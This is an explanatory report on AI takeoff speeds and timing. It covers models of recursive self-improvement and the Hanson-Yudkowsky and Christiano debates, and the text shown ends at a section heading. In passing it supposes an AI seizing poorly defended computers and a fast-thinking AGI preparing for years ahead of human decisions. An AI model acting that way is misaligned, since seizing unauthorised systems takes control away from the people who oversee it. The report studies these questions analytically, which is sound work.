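# Hard takeoff, early takeoff, and the danger of AGI that thinks faster than people

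## What hard, soft, early and late takeoff mean

"Takeoff" is the passage from AI that matches people at intellectual work to AI far beyond them. Hard and soft, or fast and slow, describe how long the passage lasts, while early and late describe when it begins. Both its length and its timing affect how much time people would have to notice that something had gone wrong and respond. How quickly the AI itself thinks is a separate matter, though it is easy to confuse with the other two.

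### The two ends of a takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the thinking work a human can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking work. Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence.

Neither the start nor the end of a takeoff is sharply defined. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which some readers would consider well on the way to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, requires only that a system perform most economically valuable work, across a wide range of fields, at or above human level. A system could meet that definition and still fail at quite a lot.

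The length of a takeoff depends on which definition of AGI marks its start. If an AI passes a lenient test for AGI in 2027 and a strict one in 2030, and superintelligence follows in 2031, the takeoff lasts four years by the lenient test and one year by the strict test, even if everyone agrees on the events. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks this happens in real debates. People with the shortest timelines (forecasts of when AGI will arrive) often predict a milder form of AGI, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

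The end of takeoff is even vaguer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the classic definition of takeoff speed, places it at an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. That is a much higher bar than outdoing the best individual humans, which a system might do long before.

### Hard and soft

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three categories by how long they last. In practice, the categories differ in how much people could do during a takeoff.

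| Bostrom's band | Length of takeoff | What people could do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days | Carry out plans that already exist, and very little else |
| Moderate | Months to years | Turn existing institutions and tools to the problem, without time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades to centuries | Try several approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |

The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* draws the line elsewhere, counting any takeoff that lasts minutes, days or months as hard. This wider definition is more useful for asking whether society could respond, since a legislature can do little more in six weeks than in six days. This report therefore uses "hard takeoff" for one that takes minutes to months, which is too short for society to adapt while it happens. A soft takeoff takes years or longer and has visible intermediate stages. Bostrom's moderate category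 includes both kinds, since it covers takeoffs of four months as well as four years. Because definitions differ, two authors who both predict a "slow takeoff" may have three years and three centuries in mind.

A single label may not fit a whole takeoff. OpenAI expects that even a transition that starts slowly would move quickly in its final stages, because an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes suddenly. This process, in which each generation of AI helps build the next, is called recursive self-improvement.

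People care about takeoff speed in large part because it affects how much advantage a small lead gives. Planned Obsolescence argues that if AI advances so quickly that being six months ahead in AI means being centuries ahead in weapons, the first country to reach AGI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others combined. In a thirty-year takeoff, the same six months would presumably matter far less.

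### Early and late

How fast takeoff happens is a separate question from when it begins. Someone could expect AGI in fifty years and superintelligence within a week of it, or AGI next year and superintelligence a generation later. Together, the two questions give four combinations, which the grid below illustrates with invented scenarios.

| | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | A company reaches AGI in 2028, and better software alone carries the system to superintelligence before the end of the year. | AGI arrives in 2028, and a series of gradually stronger systems leads to superintelligence in the 2040s, as fast as new chips and power stations allow. |
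| **Late** | AGI arrives in 2060, in a world already full of powerful computers, and spreads across them to reach superintelligence in a few weeks. | AGI arrives in 2060, and superintelligence follows around 2085, after a generation has grown up working alongside the systems in between. |

OpenAI has used a similar grid. *Planning for AGI and beyond* crosses short and long timelines with slow and fast takeoff, and reports that many at the company consider short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four quadrants. Part of the reasoning is that if AGI arrived early, there would be less hardware overhang, meaning computing power already in place beyond what the first AGI needs, ready to run more or faster copies. This causal claim is contested, and the terms themselves don't imply that early takeoffs are soft.

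"Early" has a second ambiguity. It usually refers to the calendar, but it can also refer to how much computing power exists when takeoff starts, which matters more for the overhang argument. If the world stopped making advanced chips for ten years while research on algorithms continued, an AGI built at the end of that decade would be late by date but still early by hardware.

### Steep without a jump

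A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous, though people often treat the two as the same. A discontinuous takeoff contains a jump, in which AI passes from one level of ability to a much higher one without going through the levels between. A fast takeoff only has to be short, and a smooth curve can be short if it is steep enough.

Suppose that some measure of an AI's ability doubles every month. From one day to the next it rises by a little over 2 percent, and nobody who compared two consecutive days would see anything like a break. After a year it stands about four thousand times higher. (Real abilities don't come with a convenient number attached, so this illustrates the shape of the curve and predicts nothing.)

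Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose slope is gradual and continuous at every point, though you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts roughly three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Only this last stage is takeoff in the strict sense, because there is no AGI until the first three years are over. A stage of a year or less is right at the border between hard and soft takeoff, yet people had been calling this kind of forecast "slow takeoff", a name Davidson considers a mistake.

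The reverse combination, a jump followed by a soft takeoff, is also possible. One new algorithm might turn a plainly subhuman system into an AGI over a weekend, but getting from that AGI to superintelligence might still take ten years of expensive chip-building. The two cases raise different safety concerns. After a jump, tests of last month's system may reveal almost nothing about this month's, whereas on a smooth but steep curve the results remain useful for a while and then go out of date very quickly.

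### What AI can do and what it has changed

So far "takeoff" has meant growth in ability, but some writers use it to mean growth in effects, and much argument comes from mixing the two. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. An AI that could handle all of a hospital's billing is an example of capability, a hospital that lets it do so is an example of deployment, and a health system reorganised around such machines would be an example of transformation. Apparent disagreements about AGI often concern different items on that list, though Sarma and colleagues add that substantial disagreement remains even when people share definitions and data.

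The growth in what AI can do is usually called "capability takeoff", and the growth in what it changes is called "impact takeoff". Impact may lag far behind capability, since companies are slow to change their routines and regulators may forbid some uses. It may also catch up abruptly. If rules hold back a very capable system for five years and then lapse, five years of effects can happen more or less at once.

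The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has measured impact takeoff by the growth of world economic output. Planned Obsolescence instead proposes measuring it by progress in physical technology. In its thought experiment, AI in 2028 can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields then make in each calendar year.

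On the classic "fast" view, AI research speeds up first. AI improves AI in a feedback loop that runs almost entirely in software and produces vastly superhuman systems within months. Physical technology barely changes during this period, then advances abruptly, and inventions that would have taken people centuries appear in months or even days. A person outside the AI companies would see little until the capability takeoff was nearly over.

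The "slow" view in the same thought experiment also has a feedback loop, but that loop requires machines to take over the physical side of making AI as well. It therefore runs more gradually and has visible effects in the physical world before science is fully automated. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics about AI risk hold neither view. They expect automated science to make research modestly faster, or just to keep it from stagnating, so they expect no takeoff at all. Cotra suspects that most of the remaining disagreement is about how much automated science would speed things up, so two people who predict AGI in the same year can still have very different expectations of the year after.

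### How fast the AI itself thinks

Takeoff speed, in any of these senses, is how quickly AI systems improve or how quickly their effects grow. It differs from how fast a given system thinks, just as a runner's improvement over a season differs from the runner's pace today. People tend to confuse four measures of speed here.

*Clock rate* is how many basic steps a chip performs per second. A laptop chip listed at 3 gigahertz performs three billion steps a second.

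*Serial speed* is how fast one chain of thought runs when each step has to wait for the one before. In long division by hand, for example, the second digit of the answer depends on the remainder from the first, so a friend can't start on the second digit until you've finished the first.

*Throughput* is the total work that many copies do in parallel. A supermarket that opens ten tills instead of one serves ten times as many customers an hour, although no cashier scans faster.

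*Effective clock speed* is how many times faster than a human a system completes the same chain of thought:

effective clock speed = time a human needs ÷ time the system needs

If one person takes an hour to plan a train journey across Europe, and another reaches an equally good plan by the same reasoning in six minutes, the second person has ten times the effective clock speed of the first.

A high clock rate doesn't guarantee a high effective clock speed, because a chip may need an enormous number of clock cycles for a single thought, and people disagree about whether clock rate is any guide to speed of thought. High throughput doesn't guarantee it either. A hundred copies of an AGI running at human speed will do a hundred person-years of thinking in a year, but no copy will have followed any idea for longer than a year. One copy running at a hundred times human speed does the same amount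 of thinking in that year, and it can build on its earlier conclusions throughout the equivalent of a hundred years of thought.

Wall-clock time is time as the outside world measures it. Subjective time is how long a human would need to do the thinking that a mind does in a given stretch of wall-clock time. The term doesn't imply that the machine experiences anything. Subjective time equals wall-clock time multiplied by the effective clock speed. At 100 times human speed, a subjective year passes in 3.65 days. The same ratio applies to waiting, so when a human colleague takes ten minutes to answer a question, the system waits nearly seventeen subjective hours.

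It is more useful to treat ability and speed separately, so from here on, superintelligence means a gain in ability. Ability is the range of problems a system can solve given as much time as it needs, and speed is how soon it solves them. Bostrom also counts a mind that works just like a human one, only several orders of magnitude faster, as a form of superintelligence. On that usage, anyone who moved an ordinary AGI onto sufficiently fast chips would have completed a takeoff in an afternoon, and a soft takeoff with very fast minds would be close to a contradiction.

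The terms "hard" and "soft" leave open whether a high effective clock speed makes AGI dangerous even when takeoff is soft. Suppose someone builds a brain-like AGI on chips, meaning one that uses the same kinds of learning and reasoning algorithms as the human brain. Its abilities grow gradually over fifteen years, and people can see every intermediate stage. Throughout that time, however, each copy thinks a hundred times faster than the people around it, so if a government needs a year to pass a law, the AGI has a hundred subjective years to prepare.

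## The case for a hard takeoff

Most arguments for a hard takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, but they differ on whether it would be fast because the designers are smarter, quicker or more numerous. Another argument is that a single discovery could be enough, if it left little design work to do.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician Irving John Good described recursive self-improvement as early as 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. His best-known account of it is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it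 would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates this argument from claims about speed. Suppose humans build a machine that is better than any human at designing machines. It can design a machine better than the best one humans could design. Because humans designed the first machine, its successor must be better than it is, and the same reasoning applies to the successor. Chalmers adds the condition that each machine actually does what it is capable of.

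This argument leaves open how long each step takes and how big it is. If the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and each later gain is half the previous one, then every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. Chalmers doesn't claim otherwise. Replying to his critics, Chalmers (2012) defended the view that superintelligence will exist within centuries unless specific conditions prevent it, which is compatible with either kind of takeoff.

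Good gave one reason to expect a short gap. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. If so, they would need only more money to get from one to the other. He offered no calculation to support this. He expected computers to send pulses about a million times faster than the brain, but he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to be massively parallel, because the brain does so much at once.

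### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turns the question of speed into a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort each unit of improvement takes. The relation between the two is true by definition, so it yields no predictions without assumptions about how each will change.

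Bostrom thinks optimization power will rise after AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and researchers, and the AI then starts doing some of the research. His "crossover" is the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Recalcitrance, or how hard the AI is to improve, might stay flat or fall. It could fall if researchers find one last missing insight when everything else is in place, or if a project buys ten times as much hardware or gives an AI that can read properly access to the whole internet.

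Suppose an AI scores 100 on an ability scale, human researchers supply 100 units of effort a month, and each extra point takes 20 units of effort. On their own, the humans add five points a month. If the AI also contributes effort equal to its score, it matches the humans at 100, which puts the project at crossover, and progress in the first month doubles to ten points. The pace after that depends on recalcitrance, which is how much effort each further point takes.

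| Assumption | Score after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans work alone, 20 units per point | 160 | 220 | 280 |
| AI helps, 20 units per point | 259 | 545 | 1,058 |
| AI helps, and an insight cuts the cost to 10 units per point | 528 | 1,870 | 6,083 |
| AI helps, but the cost per point rises in step with the score | 202 | 287 | 366 |

The bottom row has the same feedback loop as the two rows above it, but it ends up not far ahead of the unaided humans. So self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. The case for a hard takeoff also depends on recalcitrance staying reasonably low beyond human level, which is conjecture, because nobody has experience improving a system at that level.

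Crossover may also be further off than it sounds. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as quickly. To reach crossover, Google would need a product that did most of its employees' work. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely and that a slow one remains possible. *Superintelligence 6* considers his case weak, mainly because projects often attract more effort but extremely rarely contribute as much to their own progress as the rest of the world does.

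The same guide contains an objection to the arguments about hardware and reading. If these are easy ways to make an AI more capable, developers will already have used them to reach human level. For example, a human-level AI that could read at enormous speed would probably have read the internet already.

One reply in the discussion was that some resources may be useless to a system below a threshold of ability. A system gains little from a library, for example, until it can really understand text, and then it gains a great deal. The person who made this reply admitted that it leaves the threshold unexplained. Another commenter argued that if a system's superhuman speed and memory make up for poor judgement, it will be well past humans overall by the time its judgement reaches the human standard. That seems right, but takeoff would be sharp only if judgement improved abruptly.

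### Speed alone

In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward a version of the argument in which nobody gets any smarter. Computing power, he said, doubles every two years. Let researchers with human-level minds run on the computers they are designing, and it doubles every two *subjective* years. The first doubling takes two years of wall-clock time. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the total approaches a limit:

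2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the researchers run about a thousand times faster than at the start. The next doubling takes them 17 hours, and the four-year limit is less than a day and a half away.

In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, an email to the futurist mailing list where the argument appeared, Robin Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. Another member of the list replied that it doesn't have to be, because the scenario starts with machines that already match human researchers, and from there speed is enough. This answers Hanson's point, but only by assuming AGI at the outset. Eugene Leitl (1996) disputed the doubling. He thought hardware progress came in jumps and had already begun to level off, with memory bandwidth hardly rising.

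Besides a steady history of faster chips, the series needs each doubling to take the same amount of thought as the one before, although an explosion is still possible if that amount grows slowly enough. If each doubling takes 50 percent more research than the last, the intervals are 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and they sum to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. The series also needs thinking to be the only thing that takes time. If each generation of chips also requires six months in a factory, no interval can fall below six months, and the first ten doublings take about nine years.

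In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), Yudkowsky treated the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback rather than a forecast, and said that nothing justified an endless run of doublings at a fixed interval. He called it a least-case argument because it left out increases in intelligence, which he expected to matter more than speed. His own, bolder forecast was that, given computing power equal to a human brain's and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and a "Singularity" would follow between an hour and a year later. In support he cited an amateur's grasp of very fast future hardware, which is thin evidence for such a precise claim.

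The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had already worked out a more careful model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Here money buys artificial computer scientists, and computer scientists make computing cheaper. Write *c* for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* for the computing power a dollar buys, and set both to 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

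dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation has the community grow faster as computing gets cheaper, and the second has computing get cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set *A* so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years, as he believed the human one was doing. Combining the two equations gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

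Because the growth rate depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite at a definite date for any positive level of spending. If a year's spending buys, at the starting price, as much capacity as the entire human community has, Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

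The growth is very uneven, so the takeoff is harder than its eleven-year length suggests. In the equations' middle case, the research community is only about twelve times its original size one year before the end, and it passes a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the end. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He was least confident that computing would keep getting cheaper, because that depended on technologies nobody had yet discovered. He expected research capacity to grow a hundredfold over the eleven years, and compared the effect to giving humanity a century of inventions, from relativity to the laser, within one year.

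### The 2008 debate

By 2008 the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson had grown into a long exchange of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson, an economist who expects more gradual and widely shared growth, opened with an imaginary company called UberTool that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries at once. He argued that nobody would believe such a business plan, so we shouldn't believe it of a small team with an AI either. Douglas Engelbart, whose group pioneered the mouse and hypertext in the 1960s, had come close to trying it. He understood better than almost anyone that computers could help build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

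Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The strength of such a loop, he argued, depends on how quickly and directly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor. A better mouse helps an engineer edit a document, but the engineer's brain, which does the difficult part, stays the same. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms improves the thing that does the rewriting. He thought this difference, together with the way early gains make later gains easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's laboratory didn't. He added that an AI could seize poorly defended computers and then defend them against rivals, whereas any number of people can use a good idea. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

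In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts in the debate, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to the chipmaker Intel if its engineers could use only computers from 1998, or if they were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He said he didn't know, but he thought it would be a serious mistake to expect the older machines to slow progress all the way to its 1998 rate. Chip designers use computers but do most of their work in their heads, and the feedback from better chips to faster chip design becomes strong when the designers themselves run on the chips.

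Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, described a way for that to happen in a chapter called "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". A brain emulation is a working software copy of a particular person's brain. Shulman argued that a project able to copy its own engineers and speed them up could take off sharply. Suppose it emulates its hundred best people, runs ten copies of each, and runs every copy at ten times human speed. The project would then get ten thousand engineer-years of work per calendar year from people who already know it, while a rival would have to hire and train ten thousand human engineers to match that.

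This argument requires no new theory of intelligence, and the emulations need not be smarter than the originals. They do need spare computers to run on, which a hardware overhang would provide, and their work must be the project's bottleneck. The argument also applies to AGI that isn't an emulation because, as Solomonoff pointed out in 1985, training the first intelligent machine may be very expensive, but copying its memory into a second costs very little.

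In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that the central question is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment": when a mind gets faster computers or better algorithms, whether the extra thinking produces a larger improvement than the last one or a smaller one. Part of his evidence is that hominid brains kept growing over evolutionary time. Extra brain must have kept giving a net advantage, which he takes as a sign that improvements in the brain's wiring were making each addition more valuable. He also cites Garry Kasparov's chess win against a large crowd of people who cooperated on their moves. Adding people to a problem seems to work badly, which suggests that a single larger or faster mind could achieve things that the same amount of human brainpower, divided among many people, could not.

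Both pieces of evidence are indirect. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and Yudkowsky says that the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers are almost certainly different. According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, although hardware and algorithms were both improving exponentially. If AI research behaves like chess, exponentially growing effort would produce only steady progress. But the shape of the curve depends on the measure. A 100-point Elo lead gives a player an expected score of 64 percent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same chess programs improved exponentially.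 Nobody knows which kind of measure is right for an AI's ability to do AI research.

### A discovery that leaves little to do

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) for a hard takeoff that doesn't depend on AI improving AI. "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. In Bostrom's terms, many people who now expect a fast takeoff think AI is hard to improve and getting harder, but that automated research will grow even faster than the difficulty. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once somebody finds the right kind of algorithm. He thinks the decisive part of the takeoff will be over by the time AIs are excellent AI researchers, so recursive self-improvement will only shorten the end of an already short period.

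Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and he offers the human brain as proof. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of something like a hundred million repeating units of broadly similar design, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm applied everywhere. The instructions for building the brain fit into a fairly small genome. Yet with this one brain design, and little evolution since our common ancestors with chimpanzees, people invented farming, computers and rockets. They learned industrial design without being bred for it. In the same way, he thinks, one AGI design could learn any job without a separate research project to adapt it.

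Byrnes doesn't think large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, have this core. They get most of their power from imitating human writing, which makes them useful quickly but, he argues, leaves no clear route beyond what humans already know. A person who hears something she doesn't understand can ask what it means, while an LLM in training just becomes more likely to say the same thing in the same context. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, which an LLM trained on no grammatical text would not do. Byrnes concludes that LLMs will never found and run a large company without human help, whatever further training they get. Much of his case rests on this conclusion, which he states as a belief and declines to argue for in full. If LLMs do reach superintelligence first, a better algorithm found later would matter much less.

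One objection is that somebody would have found the core already, with so much money to be made. Byrnes concedes that such discoveries are rare, but he points out that people put wheels on suitcases surprisingly late, that the Riemann Hypothesis remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. These examples show that an elegant idea can stay hidden for a long time, but they give no reason to think that one is hidden here. The evidence for that has to come from the brain, which shows that a powerful learning algorithm exists but not that it is simple.

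Once the new approach starts to do anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, AI researchers put in millions of person-years to cross the same gap. He expects the crossing to take between zero and two years of calendar time. At the low end, a single training run might reach both points within a week. He thinks training a system from nothing to adult human level will take a couple of weeks on a modest amount of hardware, so waiting for runs to finish won't slow research much. He calls these figures guesses. His clock also starts before AGI, when the approach still looks irrelevant to most people, so takeoff measured from AGI would be shorter still. But his definition of superintelligence includes speed and mass copying as well as ability.

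Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because a system that can't rely on imitation has to work out nearly everything for itself before it is useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but nothing about that level stops it from improving further. In the most detailed reply to Byrnes's post, a commenter called Ryan countered that computers took many years to pass through the range of human skill at chess and Go. Ryan estimated that even for AlphaZero, going from skilled to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, which is a lot if hardware is scarce.

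Byrnes associates the earlier objection, that developers would use speed and copying before AI reaches human level, with Paul Christiano, who expects a smoother takeoff. On this view, a crude early version of the new algorithm could run fast on a huge number of chips and do useful work long before anyone perfected it. Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that goes away slowly, one that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of such a bottleneck. He adds that if researchers do get stuck, they can look up the missing tricks in about a hundred thousand existing papers on the brain.

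Ryan proposed that computation could be a bottleneck. The first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap could take years of work on algorithms. Well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip, somebody would have used a giant data centre to train a worse system that could automate large parts of AI research. Ryan noted that LLMs also have a simple core, which would fit into a thirty-page guide, yet they took many years to develop. In a July 2026 addition, Byrnes answers that people overstate how much LLM algorithms have improved, and that the real improvements come from LLMs' dependence on enormous amounts of data and computation, which brain-like AGI wouldn't share.

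Another commenter asked why the brain's algorithm would have to be complete before it was useful. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears. If intelligence took, say, twenty such innovations, researchers might find a few, build a weak AGI, and then spend a long time looking for the rest. Byrnes replies that a partial copy of the brain may well do something, but LLMs will already do it better, so it won't impress anyone until it is almost complete. A third commenter compared this to copying a steam engine. Inventors developed steam engines through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes's reply is plausible if researchers reach AGI by copying the brain, but much weaker if they improve methods that already work, or combine a half-finished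 brain-like algorithm with an LLM, as Ryan expected. Byrnes doubts that such a combination would help, because a habit of repeating what others say would interfere with understanding it.

If Byrnes is right, there would be very few visible signs beforehand. He expects superintelligence to appear while its developers are still testing the system, before they have sold it or even used it much themselves, in a world that otherwise looks a lot like the present one. A group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would lengthen the takeoff by months at best. He thinks the discovery itself is probably 5 to 25 years away.

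## The case for a soft takeoff, and what AI progress so far shows

Most people who expect a soft takeoff accept that AI will help build better AI. But they doubt that any single step will be large enough, or any single team far enough ahead, for the whole change to happen within a few months. AI has now advanced far enough that some of their predictions can be tested.

### Many small steps

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines led to railways, but industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment. Hanson also thinks a capable mind is messy and has many parts. If so, a team that improves one part gains only a little, and its rivals soon have the improvement too. He expected the first human-level AIs to be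 brain emulations, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster, but his argument about small innovations doesn't depend on that prediction.

Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds". He disagrees with many of Hanson's details and thinks they distract from a simpler argument. If somebody can build an impressive machine this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and it would still have been very useful. Likewise, before any AI is great at improving AI, AI that is mediocre at it will already have sped up progress.

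Christiano turned this into a prediction about world output, the value of everything the world's economies produce. He expects a complete four-year period in which output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now grows roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Christiano thinks the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI will likely last years rather than months.

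A reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how quickly AI would have to grow to fail this test. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to three times human output, because the total goes from two units to four. Over the four years before that, AI went from almost nothing to one unit, so the total went from about one unit to two. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall, and Christiano's condition holds. The same sum for other growth rates, with human output held constant, gives:

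| AI output multiplies each year by | Growth of the whole economy in the four years before its first one-year doubling |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 1.1 times |

At three or below, takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. At five or above, the economy barely stirs before it explodes.

"Slow" is a confusing name for the takeoff Christiano has in mind. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040. If takeoff is hard, 2039 looks much like today. If takeoff is soft, AI has already doubled the economy by 2039 and disrupted most of the arrangements people live by. The soft takeoff has therefore had the larger effect at every date before 2040. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect gradual progress usually expect superintelligence later, so its effects also come later when counted from now. That objection is fair, but it doesn't affect Christiano's main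 claim that people would see large changes, and could experiment on weaker systems, before the most dangerous ones existed. He expects this stage to last only a few years, though, and he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Historical data offer some support for the idea that world output doubles slowly before it doubles quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, in work for the research project AI Impacts, searched for periods in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The years from 1300 to 1600 come close. Output doubled in those 300 years and hadn't doubled in the previous 1,200, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the case technically doesn't count. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth was partly a recovery.

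Yudkowsky prefers an example from evolution, where the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, yet the first changed little and the second led to spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities went unused for a long time. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions overnight. AI companies are unlikely to overlook usefulness, since customers pay for it. This is a good reason to give the chimpanzee example less weight, but it works less well against two of Yudkowsky's other examples, the first nuclear bomb and the Go program AlphaGo, because the people who built those were already trying as hard as they could.

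### Davidson's model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson used a model to try to calculate how long a takeoff without jumps would last.

The model centers on effective compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It rises with cheaper chips, more spending and better algorithms. Davidson assumes that AI can do a growing share of the world's thinking work as effective compute rises. His best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all of this work as to do 20 percent of it.

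The feedback loop starts before AI reaches the top of that range. AI that can do a fifth of the world's thinking work can also do at least a fifth of the research on chips and algorithms, which by Davidson's conservative estimate speeds up that research by a factor of 1.3. If it can do two fifths of the research, the factor is 1.8. Investors also notice how much money is at stake and spend more. In his simulations, automation shortened the passage from 20 to 100 percent by a factor of about 2.5.

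Davidson expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during this transition, and possibly a hundredfold. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would take nearly six years at the lower rate and two at the higher one. His middle estimate of about three years implies growth of roughly 20-fold a year.

The size of the gap is the least certain part. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger needs about ten times as much training computation, so the gap could be far smaller than 10,000-fold. But AI's strengths are uneven, so it might do the first fifth of human work by memorising a lot and never getting tired, then need something different for the rest. Machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1700, but the methods used to automate that work bring us no closer to automating all work.

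Davidson gave a 15 percent chance that the transition would take less than a year if progress had no sudden breaks, and 25 percent when he allowed for breaks. He thought the chance would be about 40 percent if training AGI took much less computation than he expected. So the model people cite for gradual progress has always implied a considerable chance of a very short transition.

All these numbers date from 2023, when Davidson doubted that AI could readily automate even 1 percent of tasks. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which he wrote with Thomas Houlden in 2025, addresses a narrower question. It assumes that AI has already taken over AI research completely and can improve only software. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would then happen in less than one year, but only about a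 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. In a forum post about the paper, they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

### When each improvement is harder than the last

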